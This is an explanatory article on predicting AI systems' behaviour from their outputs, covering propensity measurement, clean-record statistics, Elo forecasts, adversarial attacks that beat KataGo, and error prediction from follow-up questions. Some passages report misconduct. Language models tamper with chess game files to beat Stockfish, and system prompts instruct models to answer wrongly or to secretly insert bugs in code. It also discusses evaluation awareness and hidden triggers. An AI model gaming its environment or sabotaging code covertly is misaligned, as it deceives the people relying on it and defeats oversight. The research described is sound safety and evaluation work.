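# Predicting what an AI system will do from its outputs alone

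## What can be predicted from outputs, and what a disposition is

Predicting an AI system's behaviour from its outputs means forecasting what it will do from a record of what it has done, without looking inside it. The outputs may be moves in a board game, labels on images, yes-or-no answers, text, or tool calls, which are commands the system sends to other software, for instance to open a file or search the web. Most people outside the companies that build AI systems have little else to go on. A hospital that buys a model for sorting X-rays, for example, must judge how the model will behave in real use mostly from the labels it produces.

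Predicting an AI system's behavior from its outputs is ordinary statistics in some settings and close to guesswork in others. Much depends on how many things the system can do, how much of that the forecaster has seen, what the forecaster is trying to predict, and how closely later situations resemble the ones already observed.

### Two ways for a channel to be narrow

An output channel is the set of things a system can emit, or the set an observer can see it emit. Predicting the system's behavior is generally easier when the system can do less, but harder when the observer can see less.

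A chess program has few moves to choose from. In the starting position the rules allow White 20 moves, so a random guess is right one time in 20, and anyone who knows some chess does better. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has far more options. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10^50 possible strings of only ten pieces. When a system has few possible actions, a forecaster can list everything that might happen next, including everything that might go wrong. But a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information about the system that gave it, and a choice among 20 moves carries at most about 4.3 bits, so it can take many outputs to tell two systems apart.

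An observer's access determines what they can see. With black-box access, an observer can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also read the weights (the numbers set during training) and the activations (the numbers the model computes while producing a particular output). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "gray-box" for partial access between the two, such as seeing the probabilities with which a model picks its words. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a developer's own teams may see everything.

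How much an evaluator loses by seeing only outputs depends on the question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares audits that have different amounts of each resource. More access only marginally improved estimates of a model's fairness gap, as expected, because that gap is a property of the final outputs. More access did help detect lies by language models, and most of the benefit came from the last hidden layer, the final stage of computation before the output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) raises a more general problem, which is that sampling outputs cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so the results depend on which prompting techniques the evaluator tries.

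### Dispositions

The word "disposition" comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links dispositions to statements about what would happen. For example, something is soluble if, roughly, it would dissolve in water. According to the encyclopedia, an object doesn't seem to need to actually behave in any particular way to have a disposition. A glass can be fragile, for instance, even if nobody ever strikes it.

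We can picture an AI system's disposition as a complete table. The left column lists every situation the system could meet, including those that will never occur, and the right column gives what the system would do in each. A situation covers everything that reaches the system: the user's message, the earlier conversation, the available tools, and any instructions from the company that runs it. If the system behaves partly at random, the right column gives a probability for each possible behaviour. A test record is a finite sample from this table.

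Philosophers argue over whether a live wire is disposed to conduct if a device cuts the current the instant a conductor touches it. The table is the same whichever side is right, because its entry for "a conductor touches the wire" is "no current". The same applies to AI systems. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness), the rows that look like tests have different entries from the rows that do not. If a model has a hidden behaviour that depends on some feature of the input, called a trigger, the rows with the trigger have different entries from similar rows without it, and a tester may never sample a row that contains it.

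Many tables fit any given record. If a tester has left only 20 situations untried, each with a yes-or-no answer, more than a million tables (2^20) agree with everything the tester has seen. To choose among them, the forecaster has to assume something, usually that similar situations produce similar behaviour. That is often true, but the observed outputs cannot establish that it holds for the untried situations.

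Papers often call a measured disposition a propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish a system's propensity, what it tends to do, from its capability, what it can do. Researchers often measure a propensity by running a collection of prompts and reporting a single rate. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that this rate depends on the mix of situations in the collection. For example, if a model flatters its user in 40% of casual chats and 5% of medical ones, a test with equal numbers of both gives a rate of 22.5%, while a test with nine casual chats for every medical one gives 36.5%.

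Their alternative keeps the situations separate. They place the model at a point θ on a scale, say from reckless to timid, and they give each test item an interval from b_l to b_u within which a model should succeed. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with probability 50%, or $500 with probability 1%. The middle option has the highest expected value, and a model can miss it by being too reckless or too timid. The probability of success is then

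P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how steep it is, and A scales the peak to 1. One factor shrinks when θ falls below the interval, the other when θ rises above it. Once someone has estimated θ from one set of items, the formula gives a forecast for any new item whose interval is known. It fills in untested rows of the table, on the assumption that a single number describes the model's tendency across all of them.

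### How a language model produces an output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is a setting called the temperature. The program then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

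Suppose a model answers a question at temperature T = 1 with "Yes" with probability 0.7, "No" with 0.2 and "Perhaps" with 0.1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the model answers "Yes" almost every time. An observer who sees only the text gets a single draw each time they ask, so they must repeat the question many times to estimate the probabilities. After 100 repetitions at T = 1, the estimate for "Yes" has a standard error of between four and five percentage points. An observer who can read the probabilities directly needs only one query.

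The probabilities multiply over a longer reply. If a forecaster has a 90% chance of predicting each token in a 50-token reply, the chance of predicting the whole reply is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Predicting text word for word is therefore mostly hopeless, even for someone who knows the model very well.

### What to forecast, and how to score it

Few people need to predict a model's exact words. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers who want refunds. The owner might want to predict one output, such as whether the model will grant the next request. She might want a rate, such as the share of 10,000 requests that the model will wrongly grant. She might want a ranking of situations, to see whether wrong refunds are more common when the customer is angry or when the receipt is missing. Or she may care only about an outcome, such as whether the shop loses money by the end of the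 year.

Being able to predict one of these does not mean being able to predict the others. Anyone can forecast the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin to within about a percentage point, even though they can't forecast the next toss. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program can be nearly certain of losing without predicting any of its moves.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Its usual coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If a forecaster predicts failure rates of 2%, 4% and 6% for three kinds of request and the true rates are 1%, 2% and 3%, then r is exactly 1 because the forecasts rise in proportion to the true rates, even though each forecast is double the true rate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used r to check whether instructions could shift a model's propensities. They told models to adopt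 levels of a propensity from −3 to +3 and correlated the requested level with the measured one. For most combinations of model and propensity, r was at least 0.9, but it was only 0.60 for GPT-4o on introversion.

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being correct. It is calibrated at that level if 80 are correct and overconfident if only 60 are. A forecaster can be calibrated without helping to find the wrong answers. For example, if 5% of all answers are wrong, a forecaster that gives every answer a 95% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated.

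A forecasting method should therefore be compared with a baseline, a simple forecast that it must beat. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, always predicting refusal is right 95% of the time, and a more elaborate method with 94% accuracy is worse than the baseline. In the same study, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' baseline was a classifier that predicted whether a model would get an item right from 18 ratings of the abilities the item demands. They then added ratings for propensities. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing). On benchmarks that the classifier had not seen in training, the propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, or about two more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On new items from benchmarks it had seen in training,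 the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

### What a clean test record shows

Failures that matter are often rare, and a tester may well see none. Let p be the true chance of failure on each use, and let n tests be independent of one another. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

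(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues credited the formula to Hanley in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) and recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

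A thousand tests without a failure put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses, though the true number may be far smaller, even zero. To bound the rate at one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure.

Even this modest guarantee requires independent tests and a grader that notices failures. Running ten prompts 100 times each gives 1,000 trials, but they aren't independent because they cover only ten situations. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/n.

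For AI systems, the most important condition is that tests include the same situations as real use, in the same proportions. Suppose 1% of production requests are of a kind that never appeared in the 1,000 tests. The clean record then gives no upper bound on the failure rate for those requests. If they all fail and the rest fail at 0.3%, the overall rate is about 1.3%, or 13,000 failures in a million uses.

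More refined methods also depend on assumptions about how tests relate to real use. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask how likely the next session is to show a type of failure nobody has yet seen. A classic estimate, due to Good and Turing, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of sessions, so 12 such types in 1,000 sessions give an estimate of about 1.2%. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary bound can fail if the developer checks after every test and stops at the first good reading, because each check is another chance to get a good reading by luck. Their basic method assumes that test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of real use. They extend it to tests from another distribution,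 provided the difference between the two is known.

The same clean record can support very different claims about agents, which are systems that act over many steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps. An evaluator audits an agent by starting it ten times at each step, and it fails every time. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before the evaluator can no longer claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the claim holds for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bounding rule supports the claim for only 10. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at each step is no higher in real use than in the audit, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka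 Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the audit does not test it.

### Predicting test results in advance

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan's post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes "prediction evaluations", which test how well people can predict what a model will do. In its main example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator. The regulator builds new tests of the same category of task with a wider variety of inputs, and describes them to the developer in detail. The developer, who cannot run the model on these tests, predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. Someone then runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. A developer who scores near 50% on these yes-or-no predictions probably does not understand how the model's behaviour carries over to new situations, and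 the regulator could respond by requiring more testing, monitoring the model more closely or blocking its release.

Chance is a weak baseline when most of the answers are the same. Chan proposes a stronger one, a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computation was used to train it. He also notes that a developer who underestimates a dangerous capability may do more harm than one who overestimates it. But a regulator who punishes only underestimates will teach developers to exaggerate. He suggests grading the reasoning behind the predictions as well.

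Chan himself raises the objection that running more tests could make the predictions unnecessary. If a wider range of tests also comes out clean, that may be reassurance enough, even if some individual results were surprising. Scoring particular developers is also pointless if nobody can predict test results much better than anybody else. The case for the proposal is that tests can never cover every situation of interest, so somebody has to extrapolate, and it helps to know whether that person can. A good score is still evidence only about situations like those in the second set of tests. If production differs from both sets in a way the regulator did not anticipate, the developer may have predicted every result correctly and still be wrong about how the model will behave there.

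## Chess and Go programs: forecasting from legal moves

A chess program can output only chess moves, so it is about the simplest kind of system to forecast. Even so, only the winner is easy to predict. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that anyone who could predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, would have to play at least as well as Stockfish.

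### Forecasting the winner from past results

Chess organisations forecast results with the Elo rating system, named after its inventor, Arpad Elo. Every player has a rating R, which rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. When A plays B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose A is rated 2,800 and B 2,400. The exponent is (2,400 − 2,800)/400 = −1, so E_A = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games A should collect about 91 points, but the formula does not distinguish 91 wins and 9 losses from 82 wins and 18 draws. The 400 is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), Elo wanted a 200-point gap, which American chess officials already treated as one class of player, to give the stronger player an expected score of roughly 75%.

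The Elo formula forecasts results well, considering that it ignores the moves. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared its forecasts with about 2.1 million tournament games between people rated 2,000 or more. White, who moves first, scored 0.04 points per game more than forecast, an average error that adding 35 points to White's rating removes. In nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2,900, White's surplus was 0.05, worth about 39 rating points. Weaker humans did slightly better against strong opponents than the formula predicts, while weaker programs did slightly worse. Applying a correction for this human pattern to programs would therefore make the forecasts worse.

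### What the forecast assumes

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their play apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player leads him to put more probability on a Kasparov win and less on a draw or a loss, but it doesn't change his guesses about individual moves.

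In Yudkowsky's other example, he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in a different part of town. The prediction depends on the friend wanting to get him to the airport, planning well enough, and knowing the city well enough. Yudkowsky claims to know Kasparov's aim only "within the confines of the chess board".

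A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coin tosses also have unpredictable steps and a predictable total, although nobody thinks a coin is steering towards 50% heads. In the discussion of *Belief in Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong, another commenter answered a similar point about pinball machines, saying that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up, but the odds of each of Kasparov's choices would not be enough to predict his result. That claim is too strong, because a complete table of the odds for Kasparov and his opponent in every position would also determine the odds of the result. But a forecaster can predict Kasparov's result from his aim and skill without that table, whereas the forecast for coins comes from the odds of each toss.

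Elo ratings give the same forecast without assuming anything about a player's aims, but they need earlier results. Yudkowsky's reasoning also applies where there are no earlier results, such as in a position nobody has reached before, because a strong player that is trying to win should handle it well. This depends on the player understanding the new situation, and the strongest Go programs have failed to understand some new situations.

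### A weakness that ordinary games did not show

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, first published in 2019, learned by playing against itself and plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

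Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. They could submit any position to KataGo's network and read its output, but they didn't use its weights. The adversary started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

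A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked premature passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired version, they got a quite different attack, which also worked on the unrepaired version.

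In this second attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. A human player would see the danger and save the ring, but KataGo reacts too late and loses the ring and the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

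This cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

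The adversary is a terrible Go player. It loses to amateurs, who in turn have no chance against KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this. If R_A, R_K and R_H are the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and a human amateur, then

(R_A − R_K) + (R_K − R_H) + (R_H − R_A) = 0,

whatever the ratings are. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur and the amateur beats the adversary, so all three brackets would have to be positive. From the 97.3% result alone, the formula would place the adversary about 620 points above KataGo.

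People can use the attack as well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo, and people could exploit it without querying the network.

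Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years before this, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. This is partly because KataGo learned through self-play, against opponents that played as it did and were unlikely to try a strategy that loses to any competent amateur. Human players had no reason to try it either. Even a million ordinary games without such a loss would have put no limit on how often KataGo could lose to the adversary, which beat it in 97% of games.

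Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a cyclic position with those on a position that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The activations diverged sharply in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. The researchers knew which positions to compare because the attack had already produced them, so this is evidence that white-box access can help explain a known failure, but much weaker evidence that it would have let them predict an unknown one.

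### Repairs and fresh attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was already in progress. By May 2023, KataGo with only 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated KataGo. The adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

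Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In the first, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the second, they changed the type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo might misjudge large rings because its network is convolutional, which means it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

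They then trained new attackers against each program. All results below are for defenders using 65,536 visits. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defending program | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
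| Vision-transformer program | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't rank the defences, and the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. All four attackers used some form of the ring. To a human the variants look alike and are about equally easy to stop, but a defender trained against one often couldn't stop the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack with no ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched more.

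Protecting the program against a known attack was easy, and the repairs made new attacks harder to find. The defender from the ninth round lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already played. A new attacker, trained without access to the earlier rounds, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, a forecast that each repaired version would lose to some new attacker would have been right every time, and making it didn't require knowing what the attack would look like. Predicting Kasparov's win was the same kind of forecast, except that this one concerns the attacker.

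These tests cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and its training has continued since. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026. His win is weak evidence about the cyclic weakness, because he started each game with a two-stone advantage and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his deciding win as a game of territory.

The match is more useful as a test of forecasts. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), Shin had put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%. If he meant each game separately, and the games were independent, his chance of winning at least two out of three was 2.8%. Computer analysis of the starting position gave him a 99% chance in the deciding game. But a program's evaluation assumes that both sides will play about as well as the program, while Shin was estimating his chance of winning with his own play, including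 his mistakes. In the first game his computed chance also passed 99%, but then, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he made an error in one corner and lost. Three games are not much evidence against his 10% estimate, and after the match he said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

### When the player can do more than move

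KataGo's failures were all moves on the board. A language model playing chess on a computer may be able to do more than move pieces, because the computer also stores the game.

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research tested this in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). They gave language models access to a computer running a chess game against Stockfish and told them to win. The models could submit moves, but they could also run commands and alter files. Stockfish is far stronger than any of these models, so they were almost certain to lose if they played honestly. The researchers counted how often each model tried to tamper with the game.

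OpenAI's o1-preview tried in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, winning about 6% of its games this way. Other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not try unless the researchers hinted that ordinary play would fail. All of these models are now old, and these rates are not direct evidence about current ones.

Ratings would not have predicted even o1-preview's few wins. Suppose a model plays at 1,500 and Stockfish at 3,500. The 2,000-point gap gives the model an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^5), or about one point in 100,000 games. The formula applies only when the result comes from a chess game, and in 6% of cases it didn't. A record of the model's moves in earlier games, however long, would have given no warning of this.

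### Does a chess program want to win?

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay posted on an online forum, disputes the common claim that a chess program is trying to win. Its author grants that an aim of winning explains the program's moves well, as long as we consider only legal moves. But many different aims would produce the same moves, and few of them would look like wanting to win in any other setting. A chess program doesn't seek out more games or protest when its opponent cheats. The essayist argues that a system has a goal only if one simple description explains what it does in general, and "trying to win" doesn't explain the program's behaviour outside the game. Training never rewarded the program for anything outside the game, so the essayist sees no reason for the aim to extend there.

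The essay was partly a response to *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied that its chess example was meant only to show that a program can pursue one goal coherently through a long game, which makes it plausible that a future system could do the same in a wider setting. He said nobody he knew at MIRI believed that a chess program would become dangerous with enough training. In his view, chess programs are safe because they can do so little that someone could check every possible move in advance, not because they lack goals.

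The essayist came to suspect that what matters is how narrow the training is, rather than the number of outputs. On this view, a language model could learn to play excellent chess without coming to want to win. Its outputs would let it do other things, but training on chess would give it no reason to use them that way.

The two sides therefore make the same forecast for an ordinary chess program, whether or not they say it has a "goal". If someone connected Stockfish to a computer full of files, it would keep returning chess moves, because it has no other output.

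The essayist's one claim about play on the board is that chess programs don't bait weaker opponents into mistakes. Shin noticed something similar in KataGo, telling reporters that even when it is behind, "it doesn't take desperate risks." A player doing everything possible to beat Shin would presumably have set traps for him. One possible explanation is that KataGo's usual search predicts the opponent's replies with its own network. It looks for moves that would work against a player like itself, so it gives little value to a trap it would see through. We can still describe KataGo as trying to win, but we will forecast its moves in a handicap game wrongly unless we include the search's mistaken model of the opponent.

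Palisade's models could do more than make chess moves. If they aimed to win by any means available, every model facing near-certain defeat should have tampered almost every time, and if their aim never extended beyond the board, none should have. Neither prediction fits the results, since the rates without a hint ranged from zero to 37%. The study doesn't settle the dispute about chess programs, because its players were general language models and the researchers had told them to win. Perhaps o1-preview was following that instruction too literally, which doesn't require a lasting desire to win at chess.

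A better test would train one of two copies of a language model to win at chess using only legal moves. Both copies would then get a losing position and access to the computer running the game, with no instruction to win. The essayist's view implies that both should tamper with the game equally often. If the trained copy tampered more, that would be evidence that an aim learned through legal play can carry over to actions the training never included.

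## Yes-or-no follow-up questions as predictors of error

A language model's answer doesn't show whether it is correct, but someone with only black-box access can get more evidence by asking the model more questions. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked models roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer and used the replies to predict whether the answer was correct.

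### From replies to a forecast

Let x be the original question and a the model's answer. The researchers add a follow-up question q_j and record the probability that the model replies "Yes" rather than "No":

z_j = P(Yes | x, a, q_j).

They put each follow-up question to the model separately, so that one reply can't influence the next. A logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, then combines the replies:

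P(answer is correct) = σ(b + w_1 z_1 + … + w_d z_d),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the propensity formula. The weights w and the constant b come from examples where the researchers already know whether the answer was right.

Sam and colleagues wrote nine of the questions, mostly about confidence, such as "Are you sure about that?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" An OpenAI model wrote 40 more, many of them unrelated to the answer, such as "Can you create images?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?" The classifier also receives the tested model's reply to "Will you answer this question correctly?", which is asked before the model answers. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the classifier also receives the probability the model assigns to each one.

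The tests used three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, all of which are now old. Of the nine datasets, Natural Questions and SQuAD have questions with short factual answers, and five others have fixed answer choices, such as whether a post is hateful. The last two contain maths problems and programming tasks.

### How well the forecasts separate right from wrong

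AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose a classifier gives three right answers scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't measure calibration.

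AUROC doesn't account for how common errors are. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the classifier based on follow-up questions reached an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B. Only 45% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong, so discarding every marked answer would have removed more correct answers than incorrect ones.

Sam and colleagues compared their method with white-box predictors, including a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations). The table gives some of their AUROC scores. The middle column shows scores for predictions based only on the reply to "Do you think your answer is correct?"

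| Dataset and model | Probe on activations | One follow-up question | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ, Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense), Llama 3 70B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DHate (hateful posts), Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.68 | 0.68 |
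| SQuAD, GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The method clearly beat the probe on factual questions and clearly lost to it on hateful posts. Its wins mean that this particular probe used the activations badly. The probe had thousands of numbers per answer to learn from and, for the 70B model, only 1,000 examples, so it may have learned accidental patterns. The wins don't mean that outputs contain more information than activations, because anyone who can read the activations can also ask the follow-up questions.

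The results were much weaker for the GPT models, the ones whose internals outsiders can't inspect. In three of the four combinations of a GPT model and a factual dataset, a simpler method that also used only outputs did better. One such method samples ten answers and measures how much they agree. The follow-up questions beat the alternatives on maths and programming, with scores from 0.68 to 0.79.

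### Why the replies need not be true

Suppose a text-only model replies "Yes" to "Can you create images?" with probability 0.3 after wrong answers and 0.2 after right ones. Every "Yes" is false, but the difference still helps predict errors, and the classifier will give that question a negative weight. If the model replies "Yes" to "Are you sure?" with probability 0.99 after right and wrong answers alike, that reply doesn't help predict errors. The method therefore only requires replies that vary with error in a regular way, whether or not the model can detect its errors or report them honestly.

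Sam and colleagues tested this by replacing the questions with unrelated sentences, one of which begins "Winds whisper through the ancient forest". The model's "Yes" probabilities after these sentences still helped predict errors, although real questions usually worked better. Adding more questions also improved the predictions, with diminishing returns. On SQuAD with Llama 3 8B, five to ten questions gave an AUROC of about 0.90, and the full set gave 0.95.

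Nobody has a good explanation of why replies to irrelevant questions vary with error, so it is hard to predict where the pattern will stop holding.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

Many interfaces return only text, so an observer has to estimate each probability p from the share of "Yes" replies when asking the question k times. A single reply, counted as 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", has variance p(1 − p). Averaging k independent replies divides the variance by k, so the standard error is

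√(p(1 − p)/k).

For p = 0.5 and k = 20, the standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. With k = 200, it falls to about 0.035. For p = 0.9, the two figures are 0.067 and 0.021. Taking ten times as many samples reduces the error by a factor of only about 3.2, but with 50 questions it raises the number of extra queries per answer from 1,000 to 10,000.

If errors lower the "Yes" probability on a question from 0.6 to 0.5, 20 samples will often miss the change and 200 will usually show it. The classifier can tolerate more noise than this suggests, because it combines the answers to many questions and some of the noise cancels. Sam and colleagues also derived that the estimated weights approach the best ones at a rate of 1/√n + √n/k, where n is the number of labelled examples and k is the number of samples. The second term shrinks only if k grows faster than √n, so collecting more labels doesn't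 make up for taking too few samples.

In their experiment, estimating the probabilities by sampling lowered AUROC by less than 0.02. But they ran it with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, a dataset about made-up answers, where the method scored only 0.59 even with the exact probabilities. Random guessing scores 0.5, so AUROC had little room to fall, and the same noise might lower it more where the method works well.

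Another option is to sample the answer several times. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tests this on a language model that runs on a user's device and whose probabilities aren't available. The researchers drew five answers to each query and had the system abstain when the answers differed. Agreement between samples was the only signal that beat the best low-compute alternative on both trivia and maths. In Sam and colleagues' maths tests, however, agreement between ten samples was hardly better than guessing, at 0.50 and 0.52. A developer would have to test both methods on the model and task in question.

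### Labels and new datasets

The classifier needs answers already marked right or wrong. Sam and colleagues used up to 5,000 answers per dataset for the smaller Llama models and up to 1,000 for the others. On SQuAD, they marked an answer right only if it matched the reference exactly. GPT-4o marked the maths and programming answers, so on those tasks the classifier was predicting GPT-4o's marks.

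They also tested the classifier outside the setting it was trained in. For Llama 3 70B, a classifier trained on SQuAD scored 0.90 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.95 for one trained on Natural Questions. A classifier trained on Natural Questions scored 0.79 on SQuAD, compared with 0.89 for one trained on SQuAD. The probe on activations fell to about 0.5 in both directions, which supports the suspicion that it had learned accidental patterns. A classifier trained on Llama 3 8B scored 0.83 on SQuAD when applied to the 70B model, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the 70B model.

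The single question "Do you think your answer is correct?" is a fairer baseline for a new setting, since its score barely depends on labels. The transferred classifiers beat it by 0.01 to 0.10. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so these results give little evidence of how well the classifiers would transfer to a very different task.

### Altered instructions and substituted models

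Sam and colleagues used the same replies to detect tampering. They gave GPT models system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) that told them to answer wrongly. The classifier distinguished these models from ones given helpful instructions with 87% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. It reached 85% and 90% using only the probabilities of the top few tokens, so the follow-up questions added little. A short quiz with known answers might have worked as well, because one of the harmful prompts cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on BoolQ from 87% to 32%.

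A second prompt told the models to insert bugs secretly when writing code and to act normally otherwise. This is harder to detect with a quiz, but the classifier was right 99% of the time for GPT-3.5 and every time for GPT-4o-mini. However, the classifiers had learned from examples of altered models, which an observer who doesn't know what kind of tampering to expect wouldn't have.

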